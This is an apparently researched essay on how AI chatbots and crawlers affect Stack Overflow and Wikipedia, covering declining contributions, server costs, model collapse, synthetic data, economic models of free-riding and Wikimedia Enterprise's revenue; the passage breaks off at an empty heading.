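Stack Overflow's monthly question count fell by nearly half in the more than eight years before ChatGPT, shrinking by an average of 0.6% a month. It then lost almost all the rest in less than four years, shrinking by an average of almost 10% a month. At the earlier rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The counts exclude deleted questions, and there has been more time to delete questions from older months, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

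Many programmers blame the earlier decline on the site's culture. Moderators closed questions quickly or marked them as duplicates, and beginners often got harsh replies. Chatbots avoid both problems, so people who already disliked the site had the most reason to switch.

Early studies tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from this older trend. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. Posting fell by 15.6% relative to the site's Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, all of which ChatGPT was less likely to affect. The version they published in 2024 raised that estimate to 25%. Xue and colleagues compared activity within Stack Overflow and found an average fall of 14%, up from 2.6% in an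 earlier version of their study.

These figures vary so much partly because activity in different online communities changes at different rates anyway. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on law or computer problems for example, with 90 hobby communities such as knitting. Between the winter and spring before ChatGPT and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The data rule out a relative fall larger than 3.4%.

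Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and got apparent "effects" as large as those in the published studies. In their own data, communities for idle curiosity lost 18.3% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

This is a good reason to distrust any single early estimate for Stack Overflow, since comparing it with other websites cannot correct for a problem that only Stack Overflow had. But the site's earlier decline would account for a loss of only about a quarter of its questions by September 2026, and it lost 99%. Reddit's steadiness is also consistent with AI having an effect, because a programming error is easier to hand to a chatbot than a dispute with a landlord, and many people go to Reddit partly to talk with other people.

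Chatbots could have driven some users away indirectly, by starting a decline that then continued largely by itself. When people ask fewer questions, experts have less to do and some leave. Answers then come more slowly, which gives the next person less reason to ask. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that the most highly rated were leaving disproportionately. This finding is consistent with such a decline, but it does not show whether chatbots or falling activity on the site drove the experts out.

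### Were the lost questions trivial?

The loss would matter less if chatbots had replaced only questions that Stack Overflow had already answered many times, and there is some evidence that they did. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found the largest drops for the most widely used programming languages, where old answers are plentiful. The remaining questions were longer, harder and better documented.

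Routine questions probably declined first, but the site now receives so few questions that difficult ones must have declined too. If just one question in fifty was difficult in November 2022, the site received about 2,200 difficult questions that month, more than twice its current monthly total. Chatbots have also become much better at hard programming problems since the early studies.

Easy questions can also be useful. A simple question, such as how a new version of a library handles dates, may be one that nobody has yet answered in writing. On Stack Overflow, the answer stayed public and comments warned later readers when it stopped working, whereas a chatbot's answer stays in one person's chat history. Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance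 of the knowledge itself. That is a fair description of the existing archive, but the archive now grows very slowly.

### Wikipedia's editors have not followed its readers

Wikipedia shows no comparable collapse in editing. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, tracking edits, editors and newcomers on English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025, both on article pages and on the pages where volunteers discuss articles and set policy. The researchers estimated whether the level or trend of this activity changed after ChatGPT's release. They found some short-term changes but little evidence that AI had altered existing trends.

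Upkeep was undersupplied before AI played any part. Over the years, participation in discussion and policy work has shrunk relative to article editing, especially in governance, and a smaller core of editors does a growing share of that work. These editors settle disputes and set the rules.

Earlier findings are similar. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* found no evidence that ChatGPT affected edits or editor numbers in the twelve Wikipedia editions it covered. Lyu and colleagues found hints that the articles most similar to ChatGPT's output, particularly new ones, received fewer edits, but they call the result inconclusive.

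Editing could still decline later. Most editors began as readers, so a fall in readership may take years to shrink the community, and the data of Reeves and colleagues end before the sharper fall in readership in 2026. Edit counts can also stay steady while the human work behind them shrinks, because a paragraph pasted from a chatbot counts as one edit, just like a paragraph researched for an evening in a library. English Wikipedia's volunteers were worried enough about chatbot text to ban it in March 2026. Reeves and colleagues removed known bots from their data, but edit counts don't distinguish text written by people from text they pasted from a chatbot.

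Ibrahim and Zaki did check for this on Reddit, using software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. The share of AI-written posts rose only two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, too little to hide even the smallest fall that earlier studies had reported there.

### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

Wikimedia runs two main data centres, plus five caching centres around the world that keep copies of recently requested pages. If a thousand people in Brazil read about the same footballer in an hour, the main data centre may have to supply the page only once, and the nearest cache serves the other 999 readers. An extra reader therefore costs almost nothing.

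Crawlers make caching less effective because they work through the whole site, including pages that no person has opened for weeks. The cache seldom has copies of these pages, so the requests go on to the main data centre. In their presentation *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Foundation employees Petrillo and Müller attribute 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic to bots. Per page view, bots cause about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people do. The 65% is a share of only the most expensive requests, not of Wikimedia's total server costs.

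Images also add to server costs because of the amount of data transferred. Between January 2024 and early 2025, the bandwidth that Wikimedia used for multimedia downloads grew by 50%, mostly because of programs that copied pictures from Wikimedia Commons to feed AI models. Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects* quotes the Foundation's original wording, which limits the figure to multimedia, but later accounts often apply it to all bandwidth. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite the 50% from the Foundation's March 2026 update, *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?*, but the Foundation had already published the same number in April 2025, so it is a poor guide to growth since then.

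Network capacity, unlike the content, is rival, because crawlers that use it leave less for readers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received 2.8 million views in a day. According to a Wikimedia Foundation post that The Living Library excerpts, Wikimedia could handle those views, but many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. This doubled normal network traffic and filled some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour. Readers caused the surge, but crawlers had already used some of the spare capacity that would have absorbed it.

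Dealing with crawlers also leaves staff less time for other work. The Wikimedia Foundation has about 40 reliability engineers, who keep the sites running, and crawlers also strain its bug tracker and code-hosting tools, according to notes from the Wikimedia session *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*. The engineers constantly have to block heavy traffic before it slows the site for readers, according to the Foundation's April post in The Signpost (2025).

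Much of the expense is avoidable. Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, and the programmer and writer Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling it instead. Labs probably still do so partly because a general-purpose crawler already handles every other website, while bulk files need separate code and go out of date between releases. Outdated files are a bigger problem for retrieval, since answering a question about today's news requires the current page. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams in one large company may collect the same data without knowing it, and that newcomers often don't understand what their crawling costs.

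A lab has as little incentive to reduce the load its crawler puts on a site as it has to pay for the site's upkeep, because most of the benefit goes to others. But crawling is easier to curb than free-riding on volunteers' work, because a host can slow down or block a program that requests too much, if it can identify the program.

Crawlers are becoming harder to identify and control. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that views by bots that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. Views by bots that do not identify themselves rose from an average of 0.9 billion a month when Wikimedia started to track them in 2021 to 4.5 billion in September 2025. Some operators ignore the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website, and some evade limits on how fast they may download. Since anyone can give a crawler a false name, a block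 aimed at one company may also affect researchers and other users who did nothing wrong.

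## How much a lab loses if the shared sources decay

A lab has a selfish reason to worry about these sources losing readers and contributors only if a weaker Wikipedia or an empty Stack Overflow makes its own products worse. The contribution game used an illustrative return of $0.40 to each of five labs per dollar of upkeep. If the true return is $0.10, the five labs together get back only $0.50 per dollar. Upkeep then loses money even for all of them combined, so a lab that doesn't contribute isn't free-riding on the others.

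A lab's return on supporting a shared source depends on what another year of upkeep adds, which can be far less than the whole source is worth. For example, a lab with a year-old copy of Wikipedia is missing only the changes made since then.

### What curated text adds to a model

Commercial labs rarely publish what they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, counts the training text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. These are the four largest sources, and Wikipedia:

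| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of training text | Average uses of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

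The institute trained on its code data about three times over, but did not use all of even its small Wikipedia set. Its Wikipedia copy dated from March 2023, 21 months before the newest web pages in the mix. A newer copy was free to download, so the institute evidently did not expect one to help much.

The 0.04% understates Wikipedia's contribution. Common Crawl's archive probably holds many Wikipedia articles and copies of them from other sites. Tarkowski and Valdelli write that labs have also used Wikipedia as a reference when checking the quality of other data, so it influences which web pages end up in the training data.

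The institute chose these proportions by experiment, using the method described in *Olmix* (2026). Researchers train very small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and pick the mixture with the best predicted scores. They suspect the best mixtures draw on every source, since people had selected each one for its quality. When they allowed the procedure to repeat scarce text more often, it gave more weight to software development and less to literature. Good text about software is therefore scarce, and a lab could use more of it.

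Wikipedia is unusually dense in facts. *LMEnt* (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia alone, using 0.03% to 4.7% as many tokens as models of similar size. They answered 7.4% of factual questions correctly, compared with 8.7% and 10.4% for two models trained on far more text. On questions about things that often appear together in the text, all the models scored 66% or 67%.

Reasoning depends more on worked instructions and reasoning examples than on web text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removed parts of a training set one at a time. Removing the instructions and examples lowered the score on a test of school mathematics problems from 0.47 to 0.03, while removing the web text lowered it only to 0.41.

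The Wikimedia Foundation makes a stronger claim, quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, that when developers leave Wikipedia out, the answers are "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable." The results for small models make this plausible for facts, but they don't show how much a frontier model would lose. Those results also measure the value of Wikipedia as a whole, which is more than a lab would lose if editing stopped tomorrow.

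### What an old copy lacks

A chatbot trained on an old copy of a source has to look up recent events, and often older facts too. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose training data included Wikipedia, and found that they could recall only about half of a sample of Wikipedia's subjects. Larger models presumably remember more.

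AI search systems cite Wikipedia more than any other source. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that it appeared in 81% of Google's ordinary results, 28% of Google's AI Overviews and 49% of answers from OpenAI's search product. Even in AI answers about brands, *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) found that Wikipedia ranked first in 11 of 12 languages. A citation shows that a system used a page, but the system might have found the same fact elsewhere. OpenAI's search product also cited Britannica, Reuters and AP, but much less often.

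Labs also need people to keep writing in small languages. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) took a Llama model from Meta and trained it further on Macedonian text. The model improved mostly at recalling facts, while its reading comprehension hardly changed. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) ran a similar experiment in Persian, but deleted the text that carried certain facts. Accuracy on those facts fell, whereas deleting a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. Knowledge from English text evidently did not fully make up for the missing Persian text. If nobody writes about a local subject in Persian, a model will probably handle it worse in Persian.

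A neglected source can also become biased. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, traced the influence of 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on the volunteers' passages and another on random Wikipedia text. The first was 32% better at predicting text about animal welfare, as measured by perplexity. Two of the three researchers belong to animal advocacy groups, and they wanted to show that such editing works. They also trained on only 118 passages at a time and did not test what a chatbot would tell its users. Still, the edits followed Wikipedia's rules, and a group with worse intentions could try the same thing, with fewer people to stop it if experienced editors leave.

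### Training on models' own output

People are writing less, and a growing share of new web text comes from earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the danger of training on such text. In what the paper calls model collapse, each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and eventually their output bears little resemblance to it.

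The rare parts disappear first because of sampling. Suppose a fact makes up one in 2,000 items of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 items to train its successor. The chance that the fact is missing from all 1,000 is about 61%. If it is missing, the successor never learns it, and no later generation can recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small Meta model on Wikipedia text. They had it write continuations of every passage, trained the next model on the continuations alone, and repeated the process. Performance got worse, but only slightly when they added 10% of the original data back at each generation.

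That second result received far less attention than the first. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. In one experiment on images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the most alarming results assume labs throw away all their earlier data before each new model, which no lab does. They do take the loss of rare material seriously, and warn that it could fall hardest on marginalised groups.

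Theorists have since worked out when human data prevents the problem. Adding synthetic text while keeping all the old data can prevent collapse, although *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that this does not make the models better from one round to the next. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theorists underestimated how much human text is needed. The earlier measure of the distance between two distributions shrinks as the number of possible outputs grows, even when the distributions have nothing in common. With a better measure, the ratio of human to synthetic text needed to guarantee stability grows faster than the square of the number of possible outputs.

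Marchi and colleagues prove that enough human text in the training mix guarantees stability. No real mix comes close to the ratio in their proof, but models trained on less human text will not necessarily collapse.

These theories also treat the human data as fixed. A lab can satisfy that assumption with an old copy of Wikipedia, so model collapse is a better reason to keep the archive than to pay editors. Upkeep matters more when a lab wants *new* human text, because the lab then has to separate that text from machine text. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the known remedies assume that a developer controls the process, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels. Wikipedia's volunteers, who banned chatbot text from the English edition in 2026, do some of this sorting for free.

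### What labs use instead

Models kept improving through 2026 while activity on Stack Overflow collapsed, which is strong evidence that progress does not require a steady supply of new questions there. Labs may still have needed the site, because its old answers remain in their training data. A better test would compare how well models handle software released since the collapse with how well they handle older software.

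Synthetic data is one substitute for human text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) trained separate Portuguese models on equal amounts of educational web text, synthetic text and a mixture of the two. On a test of school science, the model trained on synthetic text scored 32.6%, nearly matching the 32.8% for educational web text, and the model trained on the mixture scored 34.4%. A model trained on non-educational web text scored 25.6%.

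Synthetic data is often made from the shared sources. The French company Pleias built its dataset SYNTH by expanding 50,000 Wikipedia articles, chosen by volunteers as the most important, into exercises, conversations and worked reasoning. *SYNTH* (2025) reports that models trained on the dataset needed 10 to 50 times less data than others of similar or lower performance. Pleias credits the focus on worked reasoning, which is scattered and noisy in ordinary web text. It started from Wikipedia articles so that it could trace every factual statement to a source. But Pleias could make the dataset from a single copy of those articles, so its method increases the value of what Wikipedia's editors have already written more than the value of what they will write next year.

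Another substitute is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. *SynthSentry* notes that this works on synthetic data when something can verify the answers. A program can run code or check a sum, but it cannot work out whether a town has a new mayor. Somebody has to find out, and other people, such as Wikipedia's editors, have to agree that the report is reliable.

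Labs should find it easier to replace Stack Overflow than Wikipedia. A coding agent, a system that writes and runs programs on its own, can install a new version of a library, try it and read the error messages, so it may not need a forum to explain what changed. It still needs the library's source code and documentation, much of which is open-source work, so the lab still depends on the people who write the software.

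### Gans's case that AI improves the commons

Gans (2024) argues in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* that AI trained on a site's answers will probably increase the total supply of answers. In the model, volunteers on a site like Stack Overflow see a single question one at a time, and each either answers it or leaves it to the next. Each volunteer benefits if anyone answers the question, and gets a personal reward, such as reputation, for answering it themselves. Volunteers differ in how burdensome they find answering. They are tempted to wait because somebody else may answer, so the site has a free-rider problem from the beginning.

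Suppose an answer is worth 18 dollars to users and 9 dollars to each volunteer, and the personal reward is another 9. Answering costs 10 dollars plus an extra amount that is equally likely to be anything up to 10. Each delay halves the value of what comes later. These numbers are invented, but they meet Gans's conditions, and they give this result:

| | Without AI | With AI that handles extra costs up to $4.50 |
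|---|---|---|
| Volunteers answer if the extra cost is at most | $5.00 | $6.50 |
| Chance that the next volunteer answers | 50% | 20% |
| Value of leaving the question to others | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Extra costs that someone or something covers | up to $5.00 | up to $6.50 |

The AI takes the easy cases, so a volunteer who passes on a hard one can no longer count on the next person to take it. Volunteers therefore gain less by waiting, and they take on harder work than before. Gans's main result is that people and AI together cover more than people did alone.

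But the range that volunteers cover shrinks from 5 dollars to 2, between 4.50 and 6.50. A lab that wants fresh human answers gets fewer of them, although they are harder and probably more useful. If the AI could handle extra costs above 8 dollars, no volunteer would answer. Gans counts this as a gain too, because the AI then answers more than people ever did, so an empty Stack Overflow can be a sign of success in this model.

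The result assumes that the AI is free, instant and as good as a person, although Gans says small shortfalls would not change the conclusion. It also assumes that the volunteers' personal reward and the AI's ability stay the same. With new software, that ability could fall back towards zero at every release until somebody writes something the AI can learn from. The result requires the site to stay open, and Gans accepts that a site funded by advertising might lose so much revenue that it closes, in which case AI companies might have to pay for it. Gans expects popular programming languages to benefit from better AI while rarer ones fall into a vicious circle.

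The fixed reward is the weakest of these assumptions. When a site has fewer visitors, fewer people are there to award reputation points, and Gans concedes that some volunteers may resent giving free training data to companies. In the example, if the reward fell from $9 to less than $5.50, the volunteers would stop answering.

A lab could then pay people to answer. Gans finds that pay has a limited effect, because it speeds up everyone's answers and so makes each person more willing to wait for somebody else to answer. A lab that maximises profit would not pay for some worthwhile answers.

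### Contributions that flow into private pools

In practice a chatbot's answer stays in a private conversation, and the lab may keep the record, but Gans treats all answers as public. Vincent and Pham base their argument in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* on this difference between private and public answers. They consider both how much energy people put into producing knowledge and how much of the result ends up in the commons. They think AI tools may have increased that energy, because people now fix bugs and build things they could not have managed before. But the records of that work go to the labs' servers.

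Records of coding-agent sessions may be better training data than the Stack Overflow posts they replace. Most Stack Overflow visitors only read, but almost everyone who uses a coding agent leaves a detailed record of what they wanted and what finally worked, unless they opt out. Shumailov and colleagues also predicted that data on genuine human interactions with AI would become more valuable as machine-generated text spread.

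Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure". The labs keep the new data to themselves, but for now the public still benefits, because the data improve models that anyone can use cheaply or for free. One programmer's bug fix still helps another through the model. In economic terms, a subsidised club good has replaced a public good. The labs can raise the price of their models, withdraw them or change their purpose at any time, and nobody else can copy the data and start again, as anyone can with Stack Overflow's old archive.

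Some of this depends on labs continuing to subsidise their products. If they stopped, competition might still keep prices low, which would make the arrangement less precarious than Vincent and Pham suggest. Their point about copies would still hold. They also warn that people could lose the habit of contributing, leaving labs to rely on narrow pools of paid data labellers. They admit that the damage to AI itself may not have shown up yet.

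### Labs with less to lose

Private pools change the contribution game because they are unequal. A lab with hundreds of millions of users gathers far more records than a newcomer and can replace more of what the commons used to provide. Suppose two of the five labs have large private pools and get a return of 0.10 on each dollar of upkeep, while the other three still get 0.40. Together they gain 1.40 dollars from each dollar, so upkeep is still worth paying for. Now let each lab count 15% of its rivals' gains as its own loss, as before:

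| | Own return | Rivals' gains | Return after rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab with a large private pool | 0.10 | 1.30 | −0.095 |
| Each lab without one | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The large labs' return is now below zero, so they would be slightly better off if the source got worse, even if somebody else offered to pay for all the upkeep. This happens whenever they count more than about 8% of their rivals' gains as a loss. A lab in this position can let the source decay by turning down every request for money, without sabotaging anything.

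The three smaller labs could try a pact of their own. If each gives a dollar, each gets back 1.20 dollars with no rivalry but only 75 cents with rivalry at 15%. The pact stops being worthwhile once rivalry exceeds about 7%.

The danger is greatest for sources that private records can replace, such as programming answers. It is smaller for Wikipedia, because even the largest labs look things up there. Labs also differ in how much they need outside pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tested three systems with questions about brands. 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the brands' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to other sites, including 13% to Reddit. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. A company whose product relies on other people's pages has more to lose if they decay, although it may be able to switch to different pages.

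The developers that depend most on the shared sources are probably those that train only on text they are clearly free to use. In 2025 The Signpost reported on two groups that had trained models only on public-domain and openly licensed text, including Wikipedia, and that considered the results competitive. One of them, Pleias, also works with Wikimedia Enterprise to get Wikipedia's content in a structured form. Such developers have few private records to use if the shared sources decay, and much less money to maintain those sources than the companies that could do without them.

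## Wikimedia Enterprise: charging for delivery of free content

Anyone may copy Wikipedia's content for free, but about a dozen companies, including Pleias, are publicly known to have contracts to pay for its delivery. The Wikimedia Foundation launched Wikimedia Enterprise in 2021 for businesses that need the content quickly, in bulk and in a format their software can use, with a contract that guarantees the service. The paid feed is a club good attached to a public good, and is the kind of private reward that Olson thought could get members of a large group to pay.

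### What a paying customer avoids

Customers get the content through APIs, connections that let one program request data from another. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) offers three:

| Product | What it delivers | What a company would do without it |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | The latest version of a particular article | Fetch the web page and strip out the layout |
| Snapshot | A whole language edition as a file, refreshed every hour | Download the free bulk files, which go out of date between releases |
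| Realtime | Each change as it happens | Keep checking pages for changes |

A company could do most of this work itself, but it would be tedious. Wikipedia's editors lay out pages for human readers, so a table of election results may have merged cells and irregular columns, and a program has to work out which number belongs to which candidate. Since 2025 Enterprise has delivered such tables as structured data. It also attaches each reference to the part of the article it supports, which makes it easier for a chatbot to show where a claim came from. Customers can filter the text using two scores, which estimate how badly a passage needs a missing citation and how likely its existing references are to be unreliable. Wikimedia Enterprise's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) presents these features as a replacement for custom crawlers and the code that companies write to handle irregular pages.

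These services are probably worth more for retrieval, which needs current pages, than for training. A search product also needs uninterrupted access, so guaranteed service matters as much as the data.

Light users can have a free tier. For heavy users, the January 2026 announcement gives no prices and refers buyers to a sales team.

### Limits on the free route

Few companies will buy a better service if the free one is nearly as good. Foundation staff made this point at their 2025 session on crawlers, according to the Wikimedia notes. They said incentives don't work without deterrents, because most companies scraped the pages even though APIs existed, and free bulk text files had not changed that.

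In March and April 2026, the Foundation began to limit how many API requests each user can make in an hour. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) explains that about a third of API requests came from programs that did not identify themselves, and the Foundation wanted to reduce that share. The announcement directs anyone who needs a large volume to Enterprise, among other routes. The limits in *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* are higher for users the Foundation knows more about. The last column shows how long a program would need to fetch Wikipedia's 65 million articles one by one.

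| Who is asking | Requests per hour | Time to fetch every article |
|---|---|---|
| A program known only by its internet address | 500 | 15 years |
| A program that logs in with an account | 10,000 | 9 months |
| A bot that volunteers have approved, or a client the Foundation knows well | "Very high" | Unknown |

The times are rough upper bounds, because some requests can return several articles at once. The Foundation describes the limits as experimental and may change them.

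Crawlers that read the ordinary web pages have a looser limit. Wikitech's *Robot policy*, part of the Foundation's technical documentation, asks them to stay below an average of 20 requests a second. At that rate a crawler could copy all 65 million articles in about 38 days. It could also keep up with new edits, which arrive at about 324 a minute, if it knew which pages had changed. The free bulk files are also still available, and the policy recommends them. A lab can therefore still get the text without paying, but more slowly and with more work.

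Images are much harder to get for free. The same policy limits media downloads to 25 megabits a second, and at that speed a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about ten years to download. Wikimedia Commons also has no bulk copy to download. At the 2025 session, someone from Wikimedia Finland described downloading a petabyte of Commons for research as a three-month job. A project like that would now need an exemption. The Foundation exempts tools that run on its own cloud servers and may exempt others on request.

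The limits also annoy some of the people they are meant to protect. On Wikitech-l (2026), Wikimedia's developer mailing list, one volunteer complained of feeling more restricted with each change. The Foundation can stop only about 30% of abusive requests, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a repost of a New York Times article. Crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers often avoid the limits, so for now the pressure to buy Enterprise access falls mainly on companies that follow the rules.

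### Who buys

Google became the first paying customer in 2022. In January 2026, for Wikipedia's 25th birthday, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity for the first time. The list also included smaller organizations, namely the search engine Ecosia, the AI companies Nomic, Pleias and ProRata, and Reef Media, which works on fact-checking. The Wikimedia Foundation added Firecrawl, which collects web pages for AI developers, in a later bulletin.

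As Tarkowski and Valdelli noted in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are missing. xAI, whose rival encyclopedia Grokipedia copies liberally from Wikipedia, and every Chinese lab are missing too. Some of the absent companies are still heavy users. In October 2026, the Foundation said traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

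A lab may be paying even if it isn't named as a customer, because customers may stay anonymous. Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026) shows that Amazon and Meta were already customers before the January announcement, which the public had not known. OpenAI or Anthropic could also have an undisclosed contract.

### What it earns

Wikimedia Enterprise publishes its own accounts, in dollars:

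| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.35 million | 8.30 million |
| Hosting, software and customer support | 0.84 million | 1.16 million |
| Staff, contractors and overheads | 2.92 million | 3.28 million |
| Profit after tax | −0.43 million | 3.85 million |

Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue grew by 148%, while its expenses rose only from $3.8 million to $4.4 million. This was its first full year of profit, which made up for the losses of earlier years and left a surplus of $646,000. Customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Hosting, for example, cost less than half a million dollars.

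The service had 13 commercial customers in June 2025, including some in a trial period and some that give support in kind. The average is about $640,000 each, though the amounts probably vary widely. These figures exclude contracts signed after June 2025, so the total has probably grown since. The target for the following year was growth of at least 10%, to about $9.1 million.

Even so, Enterprise brought in only 4% of the Foundation's revenue, and the profit left for other work was under 2%. The Foundation allows Enterprise to provide up to 30% of its total annual revenue. A May 2025 policy set this ceiling, based on a principle of financial independence that the board set out in 2021, to keep most of the money coming from small donors. If other income stayed the same, Enterprise could earn about $85 million a year before it reached the ceiling, ten times what it earns now. Too few companies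 buy the service, or they pay too little, for it to approach that limit yet.

### Google's gifts and Google's contract

Google was donating to Wikipedia long before it had to pay for anything. Its first gift, $2 million in February 2010, equalled the largest grant the Wikimedia Foundation had ever received, according to Associated Press' *Google donates $2 million to support Wikipedia* (2010). The gift was almost a fifth of the Foundation's $10.6 million revenue target for that year. By 2019 Google had given more than $7.5 million in total, including $2 million for the Wikimedia Endowment, a long-term savings fund, according to Google's *Expanding knowledge access with the Wikimedia Foundation*.

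Enterprise now raises more in one year than Google gave in those nine years. But relative to the Foundation's size, the 2010 gift was much larger than what all 13 customers paid in total in 2024–25.

One advantage of the contracts over gifts is that companies have more reason to keep paying. Google could have stopped its gifts without affecting its search engine, but a customer that stops paying for Enterprise loses the feed and has to build a replacement before its own product suffers.

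### How much the Foundation can charge

A paid service avoids part of the problem that discourages donations. Suppose one of the five labs in the contribution game would have to spend $2.5 million a year to collect and clean Wikipedia's text from free sources. Enterprise charges the lab $2 million and spends half of that on running the service. The lab saves $500,000 whatever the other labs do, so it buys the service.

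The Foundation has $1 million left over. If it spends this on upkeep, the improvement is worth $400,000 to each lab. Because rivals benefit too, the buyer's own return falls to $160,000 at the 15% rivalry used earlier, but the buyer still comes out $660,000 ahead. The same lab would not have donated $1 million for upkeep, because it would have lost $840,000 on the gift.

If the price rose much above 2.5 million, the lab would do better to collect the text itself. Counting the small return from better articles, the exact limit in this example is about 2.8 million. The limit depends on how much trouble it is to collect the text for free, and has almost nothing to do with what Wikipedia is worth to the lab, which might be a hundred million.

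The crawler limits therefore affect revenue as well as bandwidth, because every obstacle to free access raises the price a company will accept for paid access. If the Foundation stopped publishing bulk files, it could charge more, but it would shut out the researchers and small developers whom free licensing is meant to serve. Anyone who already had a copy could also legally keep sharing it.

AI labs don't have to buy Enterprise. A lab that trains on the free files gets the same articles as Google, along with any improvements that Google's payments make possible. Enterprise addresses free-riding on the Foundation's servers fairly well, at least where companies want good service, but it does almost nothing about free-riding on the articles. Tarkowski and Valdelli call it one of the most important governance innovations so far, but they still regard payment as only a first step.

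### Credit as payment in kind

Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, and the Foundation stays out of decisions about content, so revenue from Enterprise doesn't directly produce articles. In November 2025, TechSpot reports, the Foundation asked AI companies to use Enterprise and to credit Wikipedia's contributors whenever a chatbot draws on their work, so that the site can keep attracting new volunteers. Credit would be a non-monetary way for the companies to give back, and it could support the writing of articles in a way that money doesn't.

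Wikipedia's licence already requires credit, and retrieval makes it practical because the program that displays the answer can also identify the pages it has just fetched. The Foundation has argued in a court brief that chatbots that fetch pages must follow the licences and give credit, although Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, notes that the Foundation accepts training on copied pages.

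A lab has little reason to link generously. Displaying a link costs almost nothing, but everyone who follows it leaves the lab's product, at least briefly, and any who become editors help the lab's competitors as much as the lab.

It's also uncertain how many people would come, since Google's AI Overviews have reduced visits to Wikipedia despite citing it often. A small source label at the bottom of an answer meets the demand for credit but doesn't show readers an edit button. Tarkowski and Valdelli want credit that keeps Wikipedia visible, openness about how companies reuse and change its content, and contributions back to it. According to Wikimedia Foundation slides, its staff also want to record where visitors come from, which would show whether credit from a particular chatbot brings in readers.

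Some Enterprise customers already give support in kind instead of money. The accounts include them among the 13 customers but don't describe what they provide, so outsiders can't judge whether it is worth more than a fee.

Money can do little to keep volunteers working, as a dispute in 2026 showed. After the Foundation dismissed some of its staff, many editors proposed to stop all work except removing the worst vandalism until it rehired the staff and recognised their union. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, written that June, reported that more than 1,000 editors had signed a pledge of solidarity. A strike on that scale could have stopped most updates to the encyclopedia, including those in paying customers' feeds. No contract with a lab covers that risk, because the Foundation doesn't employ the people who write the articles.

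### Dependence on customers, and secret terms

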